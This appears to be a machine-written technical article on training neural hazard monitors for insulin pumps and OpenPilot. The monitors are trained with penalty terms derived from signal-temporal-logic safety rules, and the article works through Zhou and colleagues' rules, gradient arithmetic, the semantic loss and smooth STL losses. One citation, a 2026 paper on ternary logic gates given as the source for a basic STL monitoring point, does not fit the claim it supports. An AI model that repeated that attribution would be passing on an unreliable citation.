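# Training safety monitors with loss functions that encode temporal-logic safety rules

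## Learned safety monitors, temporal-logic rules and training losses

An automatic insulin pump, or artificial pancreas, doses insulin for a person with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures blood glucose every five minutes. A program called the controller reads the value, estimates how much insulin from earlier doses is still active in the body (the "insulin on board") and sets the next dose. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure, loss of consciousness or death, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages tissue and in extreme cases also kills. A software fault, or an intruder who alters a stored value, can cause the controller to make either error.

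A safety monitor is a separate component that guards against such errors. It receives the same measurements as the controller, and the controller's commands, and raises an alarm when it predicts a hazard, here dangerously low or high glucose. Engineers can write the monitor by hand as a set of rules, or they can train a neural network on recorded examples. They can also combine the two by adding a term to the network's training loss, called a specification penalty, that grows when the output departs from safety rules written in a temporal logic. The best-documented direct tests of whether this makes the monitor more reliable come from a group based mainly at the University of Virginia, which worked on insulin pumps and on a driver-assistance system.

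### The pump, its traces and its labels

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) simulated the pump example in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. They connected OpenAPS, an open-source controller, to Glucosym, a patient simulator with models of ten real adults. They connected a second controller, Basal-Bolus, to the UVA-Padova simulator (T1DS2013), which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for pre-clinical testing. Each run has 150 five-minute steps and imitates a night in which the patient goes to sleep after dinner and eats no further meals. A trace is the time-ordered record of measurements and commands from one run.

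Fault-free runs contain few hazards to learn from, so the researchers injected faults into the controller. They froze a variable, set it to zero or to its highest or lowest allowed value, or added an offset, each time for a limited period. They made 882 injections for each of 20 patient profiles, which produced 2,646,000 samples. About 34% of the faults on Glucosym and 39% on T1DS2013 led to a hazard.

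Insulin acts slowly, which leaves time for a warning. On OpenAPS, an average of about three hours passed between the fault and the hazard. *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the later journal paper by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, reports a much shorter average gap of 6.4 seconds on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

To decide which stretches of a trace are hazardous, the group used a published risk index for glucose. It converts each reading BG, in mg/dL, into a score:

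risk(BG) = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381])²

The score is zero near 112.5 and rises in both directions, to about 7.8 at a reading of 70 and about 7.7 at 180. The researchers averaged the scores over a window such as an hour, separately for low and high readings. They marked the window as hazardous if either average was above its limit and still rising. The limit was stricter for low readings (5) than for high readings (9).

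The network learns to predict each sample's label, which is 1 if a hazard followed within a prediction window T and 0 if none did. In the 2021 paper the window runs to the end of the trace, while the journal paper uses a fixed period, such as the time a dose of insulin stays active. A longer window makes more samples positive, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. In both papers the label depends on glucose readings taken after the dose, which are in the recorded trace but are not available when the monitor has to decide.

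A rule-based monitor works from the present situation and needs no labels. One that Zhou and colleagues took from medical guidelines raises an alarm when glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180, changes too fast, or stays too long at an extreme for that patient. Anyone can read and check such rules, but one set of numbers has to suit every patient, whatever the controller is doing. A learned monitor gets its boundaries from data. The group used two kinds of network. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) receives averages of recent measurements and commands in the journal paper, while the long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the last 30 minutes in order. Both need many labelled examples of trouble, and neither gives a readable reason for an alarm.

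### Safety rules in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for describing how measured quantities behave over time. Its smallest statements compare a quantity with a number, as in BG > 70. The words "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" join these into larger statements, and temporal operators attach a time interval to them. Maler and Ničković use STL to check simulated electronic circuits in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. They derive the forward-looking operators from one operator, "until". "A until B" holds over an interval if B comes true at some time in it and A holds up to that time. "Eventually B" is defined as "true until B", and "always B" as "not eventually not B".

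"Glucose stays above 70 for the next hour" is an "always" formula:

G[0,60] (BG > 70)

The G stands for "globally", and the formula is true when every reading in the hour exceeds 70. Recovery needs the other operator. "Glucose is above 70 at some time in the next 25 minutes" becomes

F[0,25] (BG > 70)

and a single reading above 70 makes it true. The guideline monitor has a rule of this kind, under which glucose that has dropped below the patient's tenth percentile must come back above it within, for example, 25 minutes.

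The rules that matter most for training link a situation and an action to a later hazard. One of the twelve that Zhou and colleagues wrote for the pump reads:

G[t₀,tₑ] ( BG < target ∧ BG′ < 0 ∧ IOB′ ≥ 0 ∧ IOB > β ∧ keep_insulin ⇒ F[0,T] H1 )

IOB is the insulin on board, a prime marks a rate of change, β is a threshold, and H1 is the hazard of too much insulin. Under the rule, whenever during the run glucose is below target and falling, the insulin on board is above β and not shrinking, and the controller leaves the dose unchanged, the hazard follows within time T. The researchers derived such rules through a hazard analysis. They listed the accidents and hazards, chose the relevant variables, went through the combinations of context and action, and kept those that might lead to a hazard.

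While the pump is running, a monitor can check only the part of this formula before the arrow, because the rest concerns the future. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) states that, in general, a formula that looks b steps ahead needs measurements up to time t + b, but a monitor at time t has none later than t. A rule-based monitor therefore raises its alarm as soon as the context and the action match, and relies on the rule to predict the hazard. Logic alone does not guarantee that the hazard will follow, so if the experts misjudged the context or set β badly, the formula will be false on some traces and the alarm will be wrong.

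A true-or-false answer also leaves out how close a trace came to the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. The satisfaction margin, which the STL literature calls robustness, measures this with a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. For BG > 70, the margin is BG − 70. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over the interval, like a long "and", and "eventually" takes the maximum. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives the example "x is always above 3", whose margin is the smallest of x₀ − 3, x₁ − 3 and so on.

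Take three patients with four readings each over a quarter of an hour, and the formula G[0,15] (BG > 70):

| Readings (mg/dL) | Formula | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 95, 82, 76 | true | 6 |
| 110, 92, 79, 71 | true | 1 |
| 110, 90, 74, 66 | false | −4 |

The true-or-false answer groups the second patient with the first, although a patient at 71 and falling is much closer to the third. The margin also has limitations. Because "always" keeps only the worst reading, one brief dip to 66 scores the same −4 as a whole night at 66. A rule that combines glucose with insulin on board takes the minimum of two numbers in different units, so the result depends on how an engineer scales them.

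### How a network learns from labels

A plain monitor is trained on labels alone, without these formulas. For each sample, the network outputs a probability p that a hazard will follow within the prediction window. The usual training loss for this two-class problem is cross-entropy, which is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. For a sample that did precede a hazard, the loss is about 0.11 if the output is 0.9 and about 2.30 if the output is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training computes how the loss would change with a small change in each of the network's weights, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the training data many times.

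This loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels. If a dangerous situation occurs in only a few training traces, the total loss is nearly the same whether the network handles it well or badly. A penalty based on expert rules could address this problem.

### Counting errors when early alarms are welcome

Two error rates describe a monitor's mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases in which it raised an alarm anyway. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that it missed. F1 combines hits and both kinds of mistake in one score between 0 and 1:

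F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples should trigger an alarm, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also raises 45 false alarms. Its false-negative rate is 10%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and its F1 is 0.77. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94.5%, which makes the monitor look better than it is because safe samples are so common. In the OpenPilot tests of Zhou and colleagues, a monitor built on a physical model of the car missed 90% of the hazards and had an F1 of only 0.17, but its accuracy was still 0.79.

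Learned monitors have clearly higher F1 scores than untuned rules. In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) measured an F1 of 0.73 for a rule-based monitor and 0.89 for a plain MLP on Glucosym. On T1DS2013, the rule-based monitor scored 0.56 and the MLP scored 0.71.

False alarms can create new hazards if the pump acts on them. When Zhou and colleagues added automatic dose correction to a plain MLP monitor, the correction prevented 39% of the hazards but introduced 177 new ones by changing doses that needed no correction.

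Comparing warnings with hazard times sample by sample can count a correct early warning as two errors. If a monitor warns an hour before glucose becomes dangerous, this method records a false alarm at the time of the warning and a miss at the time of the hazard. The group therefore counted in two other ways.

Counting by sample with a tolerance window accepts any alarm within a set time δ before the hazard. Suppose δ is one hour, or twelve steps, and a single hazardous reading comes at step 100. The window runs from step 88 to step 100. If the only alarm comes at step 91, steps 88 to 90 count as misses and steps 91 to 100 as hits, because one alarm covers the rest of the window. An alarm at step 60 counts as a false positive, even if the monitor detected the fault that later caused the hazard.

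Counting by whole simulation does not use the tolerance window. It splits each trace when the fault starts and scores the two parts separately. Any alarm in a part that contains a hazard counts as a hit, however early or late, while a single alarm in a part without a hazard makes the whole part a false positive. Without the split, a chance alarm before the fault would count as a hit for a hazard hours later.

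The results depend a good deal on whether errors are counted by sample or by simulation. In the 2021 tests on Glucosym, a decision tree (a learned chain of threshold questions) had a false-positive rate of 8% by sample, where each sample is a single five-minute step, and 56% by simulation. The rate by simulation is closer to a patient's experience because it corresponds to the share of hazard-free nights with at least one false alarm.

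### What "more reliable" can mean

A training method can make a monitor more reliable in one sense while leaving it unchanged or making it less reliable in another. Three senses of reliability matter for penalty training.

The most common result is fewer errors on held-out traces, which are recorded runs that the network did not see in training. In the journal paper, Zhou and colleagues trained on 80% of the traces for a given patient or vehicle and tested on the remaining 20%. The test runs therefore had the same patient or vehicle as the training runs, and they also shared the simulator and the types of fault.

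Reliability can also mean a low flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change after a small disturbance of the measurements or commands. Zhou and colleagues call this robustness error, but it is unrelated to robustness in STL. The 2021 monitor was designed on the assumption that other safeguards keep its sensor readings clean, and disturbed inputs test it without that protection. The flip rate is calculated without labels, so a monitor that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score of zero, and the figure means little without F1.

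The most demanding sense is fewer errors on kinds of trace absent from training, such as those from a new patient, an unfamiliar fault or a different controller. Patients alone differ widely. Across the ten Glucosym profiles, the share of injected faults that ended in a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that data-driven methods commonly do worse on unseen scenarios. They offer expert rules as part of the solution because the rules come from hazard analysis rather than a particular collection of faults. If that reasoning is right, a penalty should help most on unfamiliar traces, and a test on held-out runs from the same simulator would largely miss the benefit.

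## How a safety rule becomes a penalty term

Zhou and colleagues derive their expert rules by starting from possible accidents and working back to the commands that could cause them. They write the rules as STL formulas, then reduce all the formulas to a single rule verdict r for each training sample, which is 1 if the rules flag the sample as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The penalty grows with the gap between r and the network's output.

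### From accidents to rules

The analysis builds on the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in which safety depends on keeping control actions within limits that suit the system's current state. For example, giving more insulin is right when a glucose reading is 250 but dangerous when it is 75. A fixed dose limit cannot distinguish these cases, so each rule has to combine a context with an action.

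Analysts begin by listing the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the insulin pump, the two hazards are too much insulin and too little. In the driving example, OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control keeps a target distance from the vehicle ahead. The accidents to prevent are hitting that vehicle, being hit from behind, and causing a traffic jam. Following too closely could lead to the first, and braking to a standstill with no vehicle ahead could lead to the other two.

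Next, the analysts choose the variables that describe the context. For the pump, these are glucose, insulin on board and the rate of change of each. For the car, they are headway time (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed), relative speed (positive when the car is closing in) and the rate of change of relative speed. The analysts can leave the thresholds unspecified at this stage, for example by writing "insulin on board below β" without giving β a value.

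The analysts then write out every combination of context and action. Glucose can be above or below target, and glucose and insulin on board can each rise, fall or hold steady. The controller can increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations, even without a threshold on the amount of insulin on board. Finally, they keep the combinations that might lead to a hazard. Zhou and colleagues arrived at twelve rules for the pump, some covering several combinations, and six for the car.

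Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain that the list of accidents and hazards needs input from clinicians, and that an analyst has to choose the variables by hand. Software can list the combinations, and simulation can help identify the dangerous ones. Checking every combination guards against overlooking one, but it cannot make up for a missing variable. The pump's variables do not include meals or exercise, so a rule can react to a meal only after glucose has begun to rise.

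The shortest pump rule is number 10. In the journal paper it reads:

G[t₀,tₑ] ( BG < β ∧ ¬stop_insulin ⇒ F[0,T] H1 )

Whenever glucose is below a threshold and the controller does anything other than stop the insulin, the hazard of too much insulin follows within time T. The first driving rule has the same structure:

G[t₀,tₑ] ( HWT < β ∧ RS > 0 ∧ RS′ > 0 ∧ ¬decelerate ⇒ F[0,T] H3 )

HWT is headway time, RS is relative speed and H3 is the hazard of following too closely. The rule covers a car that is near the vehicle ahead, is closing in faster and faster, and is not braking. Another rule covers the opposite mistake, braking when the vehicle ahead is far away and pulling away.

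The group made the safe region small and the unsafe region large so that the analysis would not miss an unsafe command. As a result, the rules also flag some situations that turn out well.

Some of these variables have to be calculated from the recorded traces. The pump's log holds a series of insulin rates, so the monitor calculates the slope of recent values to determine whether the controller is increasing or decreasing the dose. The monitor also estimates insulin on board from past doses. In the group's formula, the effect of a dose peaks after about 75 minutes and then declines to zero. An error in this estimate can change the verdict even if the rule is correct.

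### Why the labels come from a separate source

The rules already sort samples into unsafe and not flagged. If they also provided the labels, every label would match the rules' verdict, and the network would learn to copy the rules, including their mistakes. Test scores would then measure how well it copied the rules rather than whether it detected real hazards.

Zhou and colleagues instead label the pump data by what happened to the patient, using the glucose risk index, which is calculated from glucose readings alone. The rules use the controller's command and the current context, but no later readings.

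The two sources also have different boundaries. The index limits of 5 and 9 correspond to steady readings of about 77 and 187 mg/dL, and a hazard also requires the average risk to be rising. Rule 10 in the 2022 paper has a fixed threshold of 70 mg/dL. It flags a sample in which a patient's glucose has dipped to 68 and is recovering, and the controller has reduced the insulin without stopping it. The label for that sample is 0 if the average risk is already falling and no hazard follows.

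The mismatch is larger for the car. The researchers labelled a driving sample as hazardous if the distance to the vehicle ahead was zero or less, or if the car had stopped completely with a large gap ahead, for example more than 100 metres. In the hazard analysis, though, the hazard begins when the car fails to keep a safe distance, which happens well before contact. A car that follows too closely and then brakes in time was in a hazardous state by that definition, but its label is 0.

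### From formulas to a verdict

To calculate the verdict, Zhou and colleagues first aggregate the measurements over a short window, for instance by averaging them. An indicator function then gives 1 if the result satisfies at least one of the formulas, and 0 if it satisfies none. They use the formulas' original thresholds here, and use thresholds fitted to data only in a separate rule-based monitor.

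This definition can give the wrong verdict if applied literally to the formulas in the journal paper. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. If a patient's glucose is steady at 130 and the controller leaves insulin unchanged, the context of rule 10 does not apply. The implication is therefore true, so the sample satisfies the formula and the verdict is 1 (unsafe).

The verdict would be 1 for every sample. Rule 1 applies only when glucose is above target, and rule 6 only when it is below, so at least one of them always has a false context. A rule with a false context counts as true, and one true rule is enough to make the verdict 1. The penalty would then push the network towards an alarm regardless of the patient's condition.

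The 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues avoids the problem because its table of rules contains only the context and the action. The 2021 paper has yet another version, in which the formula states what the controller should do. Rule 10 shows the difference:

| Source | Rule 10 | The situation is dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | G[t₀,tₑ] ( BG < β ⇒ stop_insulin ) | the formula is false |
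| Zhou and colleagues, 2022 | BG < 70 ∧ ¬stop_insulin | the formula is true |
| Zhou and colleagues, journal paper | G[t₀,tₑ] ( BG < β ∧ ¬stop_insulin ⇒ F[0,T] H1 ) | the part before the arrow is true |

The indicator works with any of these versions as long as it tests for the context and the action together. Its published formula includes only the state variables, so an implementation has to add the command. Without the command, rule 10 would give the same result for a stopped pump as for a running one.

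Even with this reading, the verdict can be wrong. The 2022 table omits the journal paper's thresholds on insulin on board, so rules 3 to 5 together flag every decrease in insulin while glucose is above target and falling. The verdict is 1 even when the controller reduces insulin to keep glucose from going too low.

Averaging can cause the opposite error. If the last six readings are 95, 88, 81, 74, 68 and 62, the average is 78. Checking rule 10 against the average gives 0, although the latest reading is well below 70.

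### The loss for one sample

The training loss adds the gap between output and verdict to the usual cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy(p, y) + w × |p − r|

Here p is the predicted probability of "unsafe", y is the label and w is the penalty weight. Because r is either 0 or 1, the penalty before weighting is 1 − p for a flagged sample and p for an unflagged one.

The papers describe the network's output as binary, and Zhou's *Context-aware Assurance in Cyber-Physical Systems* codes it as 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The penalty, however, has to use the probability p. If the program first rounded p to 0 or 1, a small change in the network's weights would almost never change the penalty, so the penalty's gradient could not guide training.

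Suppose a sample has a glucose of 65, the controller has not stopped the insulin, and a hazard followed later. Rule 10 gives r = 1, and the label is y = 1. If the network outputs p = 0.3 and the penalty weight is 1, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.3 = 1.204 and the penalty is |0.3 − 1| = 0.7, so the total loss is 1.904.

### How strongly the penalty pushes

How much the penalty changes the network depends on its gradient, not its size. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the network's output changes. Zhou and colleagues give the loss without its gradient, but the gradient can be derived in a few lines of calculus.

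The network computes a score z, called the logit, which can be any real number, and converts it to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The networks of Zhou and colleagues end in a softmax layer, which converts several scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, softmax gives the same formula, where z is the difference between the two scores. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p).

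The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)). Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives the gradient on the logit:

label term: p − y

For a flagged sample the penalty is w(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is −w. The same multiplication gives:

penalty term, r = 1: −w·p(1 − p)

The gradient is positive for an unflagged sample. Training moves the logit opposite to the gradient, so a negative gradient makes an alarm more likely.

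In the worked example the label term is −0.7 and the penalty term is −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21. Although the penalty makes up more than a third of the loss, it contributes less than a quarter of the gradient. The gap widens as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. These are the values for y = 1, r = 1 and w = 1:

| Output p | Penalty | Gradient from label | Gradient from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
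| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

At p = 0.01, the network misclassifies a dangerous sample as safe with high confidence. The penalty is close to its maximum, but its gradient is close to zero because the curve that converts z into p is nearly flat there. The cross-entropy gradient stays large because cross-entropy rises ever more steeply as p approaches 0, which cancels the flatness of the curve. When the label and the verdict are both 1, the penalty multiplies the gradient from the label by 1 + w·p. With w = 1, it increases that gradient by 50% at p = 0.5 but by only 1% at p = 0.01.

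A different calculation applies when the label and the rules disagree. For an output of 0.3 and a weight of 1, the four possible cases are:

| Label | Rule verdict | What happened | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a hazard followed, and a rule flagged the sample | −0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | a hazard followed, but no rule flagged the sample | −0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | no hazard and no flag | +0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | a rule flagged the sample, but no hazard followed | +0.09 |

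In the last case, the label term lowers the alarm probability with a gradient of 0.30, and the rule term cancels 0.21 of that, leaving 0.09. The network still learns the correct answer for this sample, but slowly. If the rule weight is 1 or less, the label term is larger at every p between 0 and 1. At a higher weight, the rules override the label at some values of p.

A verdict of 0 means only that no rule matched, but the penalty lowers the alarm probability as if the sample were safe. A gap in the rules therefore makes the network less likely to raise an alarm. The rules in the 2022 table cover 21 of the 72 combinations of context and action, and rule 10 adds readings below 70. Many of the remaining combinations are harmless, but some are doubtful. For example, no rule matches if glucose is steady at 85, below the target, and the controller increases the insulin. Restricting the penalty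 to flagged samples would keep gaps in the rules from lowering the alarm probability, but the published formula applies to every sample.

### A second label that training cannot change

The verdict r for a sample depends on recorded measurements and a recorded command. Training can change p but not r, so a program could calculate all the verdicts once before training and store them beside the labels. In effect, the penalty gives each sample a second label made by the rules. The gradient passes only through p, not through the logic.

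The penalty therefore does not depend on the satisfaction margin. With insulin still running, readings of 69 and 45 both give r = 1 under rule 10. Training also cannot improve a badly chosen threshold β, because β is a fixed part of the verdict.

The verdict also adds no new observation, because the rules use measurements and commands that the network already receives. The rules contribute an expert judgement on how to interpret those inputs.

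The hazard analysis covers combinations that may never occur in the training data, but the penalty applies only to samples that do. This limits how well expert rules can prepare a monitor for unfamiliar situations. If no training trace contains a glucose of 50 with rising insulin, the rule for that situation never affects the loss, and the network can respond correctly to it only by generalising from other samples. Since a verdict needs no later readings, engineers could compute it for unlabelled recordings or even invented samples, but Zhou and colleagues applied the penalty to labelled simulation traces.

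The rules are used only during training. As Zhou and colleagues note, a monitor trained with the penalty has the same architecture as one trained without it and takes no longer to run. Only its weights differ. Nothing in the trained network prevents it from outputting 0.1 where rule 10 calls for an alarm. The introduction to the journal paper uses the word "encourage", which is more accurate than Zhou's statement that the loss function "enforces" the safety properties.

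Both papers also say the method makes the monitor more transparent. In the 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that the rules offer a simple way to check the network's output, but an engineer could check a monitor trained without the penalty against the same rules just as easily. The penalty may bring the network's answers closer to the rules, but it does not make the reasons for an individual alarm easier to understand.

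### The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues

The 2022 paper calls its penalty a "semantic loss", a term from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The 2017 loss also has a weight w and is added to an ordinary training loss, but it measures something different and applies to networks with several outputs that are connected by a logical constraint.

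Suppose each output pᵢ is the probability that a statement Xᵢ is true, and imagine drawing every statement as true or false independently with those probabilities. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the draw satisfies the constraint α. Up to a constant factor, it is:

L(α, p) = −ln Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum runs over all true-or-false assignments that satisfy α. For each assignment, the first product covers the statements it makes true and the second covers those it makes false.

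Suppose a monitor has two separate outputs, 0.7 for "safe" and 0.4 for "unsafe", and the constraint is that exactly one of them is true. "Safe" alone has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and "unsafe" alone has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The constraint therefore holds with probability 0.54, and the loss is −ln 0.54 = 0.62. With outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, the probability rises to 0.905 and the loss falls to 0.10. Outputs of 0.05 and 0.95 give the same loss, because exactly one must be true but the constraint doesn't specify which.

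Here the gradient does pass through the logic. The slope of the loss is −0.37 for the "safe" output and +0.74 for the "unsafe" output, so training raises the first and lowers the second. Each slope depends on the value of the other output. If "safe" were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the slope for "unsafe" would be negative and training would raise the "unsafe" output. The outputs don't interact this way in the penalty of Zhou and colleagues, because it compares one output with one fixed number.

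Xu and colleagues derived their loss function from a set of axioms and proved that it is the only function that satisfies them all, up to a constant factor. A stricter constraint can never have a lower loss, and an output that satisfies the constraint with certainty has a loss of zero. Differently written formulas with the same meaning have the same loss. Xu and colleagues contrast this with fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. When they tried two fuzzy versions of the exactly-one constraint, one gave a constant value of 1 and the other differed from 1 by less than 0.01, so neither provided a usable training signal.

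Another axiom allows a direct comparison with the disagreement penalty. If the constraint is that one statement is true, the axiom requires the semantic loss to equal the cross-entropy for the corresponding label, −ln p. This is the case for a monitor with one output and a verdict of 1. The probability that a random draw would disagree with the rules is |p − r|. Zhou and colleagues use this probability as their penalty, while the semantic loss is −ln(1 − |p − r|).

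This change of formula has a large effect on confident outputs. For a flagged sample with p = 0.01, the gradient of the semantic loss is −0.99, about a hundred times that of the disagreement penalty. The stronger gradient is useful if the rule is right and the network has missed a danger, but it does more harm if the rule is wrong. For example, if a flagged sample with label 0 is trained on its own with a weight of 1, cross-entropy on both the label and the verdict would bring the output to 0.5, while the disagreement penalty would still let it move to 0, the correct answer. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much the engineers trust the rules.

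The experiments of Xu and colleagues are a poor guide to what the penalty will do for a monitor, because their large gain came from training with few labels, and Zhou and colleagues had a label for every simulated sample. Xu and colleagues tested the exactly-one constraint on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With only 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With every image labelled, it raised accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.4%. Xu and colleagues explain that a network trained on full labels already satisfies the constraint almost perfectly, so the extra loss is nearly always zero.

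The penalty still helped with fully labeled data when the constraint was harder to satisfy. In a second experiment, the network had to mark the edges of the shortest path through a small grid, and the constraint required the marked edges to form a connected path between the right endpoints. The penalty raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70% and the share of completely correct answers from 6% to 29%, but slightly lowered the share of individual edges marked correctly, from 86% to 83%. The gain came from coordinating many outputs, so a monitor that gives a single probability cannot benefit in the same way.

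Even the semantic loss only penalizes violations during training. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, a later paper by Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a network layer that guarantees predictions consistent with the constraints. A safety monitor with such a layer would also have to follow any mistakes in the rules.

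## Penalties computed on predicted trajectories

The disagreement penalty compares one probability with a verdict that training cannot change. Other penalties suit monitors that predict the next readings and raise an alarm if any of them falls in an unsafe range. During training, a program applies a temporal formula to the network's forecast and adds a penalty if the forecast violates it. Because the forecast depends on the network's weights, so does the margin by which it satisfies or violates the formula, and the gradient passes through the formula into the network.

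### How an "always" rule produces a gradient

Suppose the network forecasts glucose readings of 95, 84, 76 and 68, and the rule requires glucose to always stay above 70. The margins are 25, 14, 6 and −2. Because the rule must hold at every reading, the margin of the whole forecast is the smallest, −2. The simplest penalty is this margin with its sign reversed, which is 2 here.

Raising the last forecast by 1 raises the margin by 1, while raising any other forecast leaves the margin at −2. The last forecast therefore receives the entire gradient, and the steep fall before it has no effect on training. Under an "eventually" rule, only the highest forecast receives a gradient.

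Smooth versions of the minimum and maximum spread the gradient. For margins m₁ to mₙ, the soft minimum is:

softmin = −(1/k) × ln( e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ) )

The number k is the sharpness. Each reading's share of the gradient is its own exponential divided by the sum. With k = 0.1, the four exponentials are 0.08, 0.25, 0.55 and 1.22, which add up to 2.10. The soft margin is −10 × ln 2.10, or about −7.4. A higher sharpness brings the value closer to the true margin but concentrates the gradient again:

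| Sharpness | Margin | Share at 95 | Share at 84 | Share at 76 | Share at 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7.4 | 4% | 12% | 26% | 58% |
| 0.5 | −2.04 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | −2.00 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| hard minimum | −2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At low sharpness, the soft margin can also have the wrong sign. The soft minimum is below the true minimum by up to ln(n)/k, or about 25 mg/dL for an hour of twelve readings at k = 0.1. A forecast that stays at 90 for the whole hour satisfies the rule with a margin of 20, but its soft margin is −4.8.

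The soft maximum errs in the opposite direction, by overestimating the margin. A forecast of 60, 62, 64 and 66 does not satisfy "eventually above 70", and its true margin is −4, but the soft maximum at k = 0.1 is +7.1. Low sharpness therefore makes "always" rules too strict and "eventually" rules too lenient. Engineers can train with the soft version and use the hard version for the final verdict. They also have to choose the sharpness again for each unit of measurement, because k = 0.1 has a different effect on margins in metres than on margins in mg/dL.

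### Safe forecasts and accurate forecasts

In the example, training raises all four forecasts. Changing predictions this way is useful for a robot planning its own path, because the robot will follow the corrected plan. But a monitor's forecast doesn't control the patient's glucose. If the patient's glucose is heading for 68, a forecast of 72 is less accurate and prevents the alarm.

The loss still includes the ordinary forecast error, which pulls the forecast back towards the recorded value and so works against the penalty. A penalty of this kind can help a monitor only if the rule describes what real traces do. A rule about what engineers want to happen belongs in the alarm condition, where the monitor checks the finished forecast against it.

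### Losses with machine-checked proofs

Nested temporal operators are easy to program incorrectly. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier and Whyte (2022) examined the code for an earlier method by Innes and Ramamoorthy. The code's "not equal" comparison differed from the one in Innes and Ramamoorthy's paper, and the code had no loss for the "until" operator.

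To rule out such errors, they defined the logic and its loss in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They used linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which counts time in steps and has no numeric intervals. Their loss measures how much a trajectory violates a rule, so "always" becomes a soft maximum of the losses at each step.

They proved that as the smoothing shrinks to zero, the loss tends to zero exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. They also proved that for any positive smoothing, the derivative function they defined is the true derivative of the loss. Isabelle generated the program code from the definitions, and the PyTorch training library called that code. The proofs assume exact real numbers, so they don't cover the rounding in the program.

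In the experiments, a network learned to imitate a demonstrator's path of 100 points across a plane. The total loss was the imitation error plus a weighted rule loss. The two losses, averaged over five runs, were:

| Rule | Rule loss, without → with penalty | Imitation loss, without → with penalty | Did the plotted path satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay at least 0.1 from a point | 0.0789 → 0.0239 | 0.0047 → 0.0146 | yes |
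| reach two given points | 0.1238 → 0.0049 | 0.0052 → 0.0312 | yes |
| stay below a line until far enough right | 0.0970 → 0.0207 | 0.0036 → 0.0158 | crossed slightly early |
| avoid one point, reach another, stay below a line (weight 1) | 0.1612 → 0.0291 | 0.0044 → 0.0318 | not fully |
| the same (weight 4) | 0.1611 → 0.0269 | 0.0055 → 0.0358 | yes |

Most of the rule loss left in the first row comes from the smoothing, which gives a loss of about 0.023 even to a path well clear of the point at every step. The imitation loss rose three- to sevenfold because the demonstrator's paths broke the rules, so the network could not both satisfy the rules and copy the demonstrator. The same conflict would arise in training a monitor if the training traces contained real hazards and the penalty applied to unsafe forecasts.

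The proofs also made testing slower. A full test took a few minutes to a few hours because the generated code could not run on a graphics processor.

*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to signal temporal logic, including nested operators and "until". The method also accepts irregularly timed samples, which would suit a glucose sensor that sometimes misses a reading. The program goes through the samples in order and subtracts each time gap from the rule's interval. If a rule covers 5 to 10 seconds ahead and the next sample comes 3 seconds later, the interval becomes 2 to 7. A sample counts when the interval contains zero.

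Chevallier and colleagues proved that the derivative is correct and that the sign of the margin gives the right verdict in the limit of no smoothing. The theorem does not cover a margin of exactly zero, and their formula can produce a zero where the standard margin is negative. The formula checks whether a sample lies inside the interval by comparing the margin with the remaining time, as if both had the same unit. For the rule "above 70 for the next 15 minutes" and readings of 66, 80, 90 and 95, the first at time zero, the standard margin is −4, but the GradSTL value without smoothing is 0.

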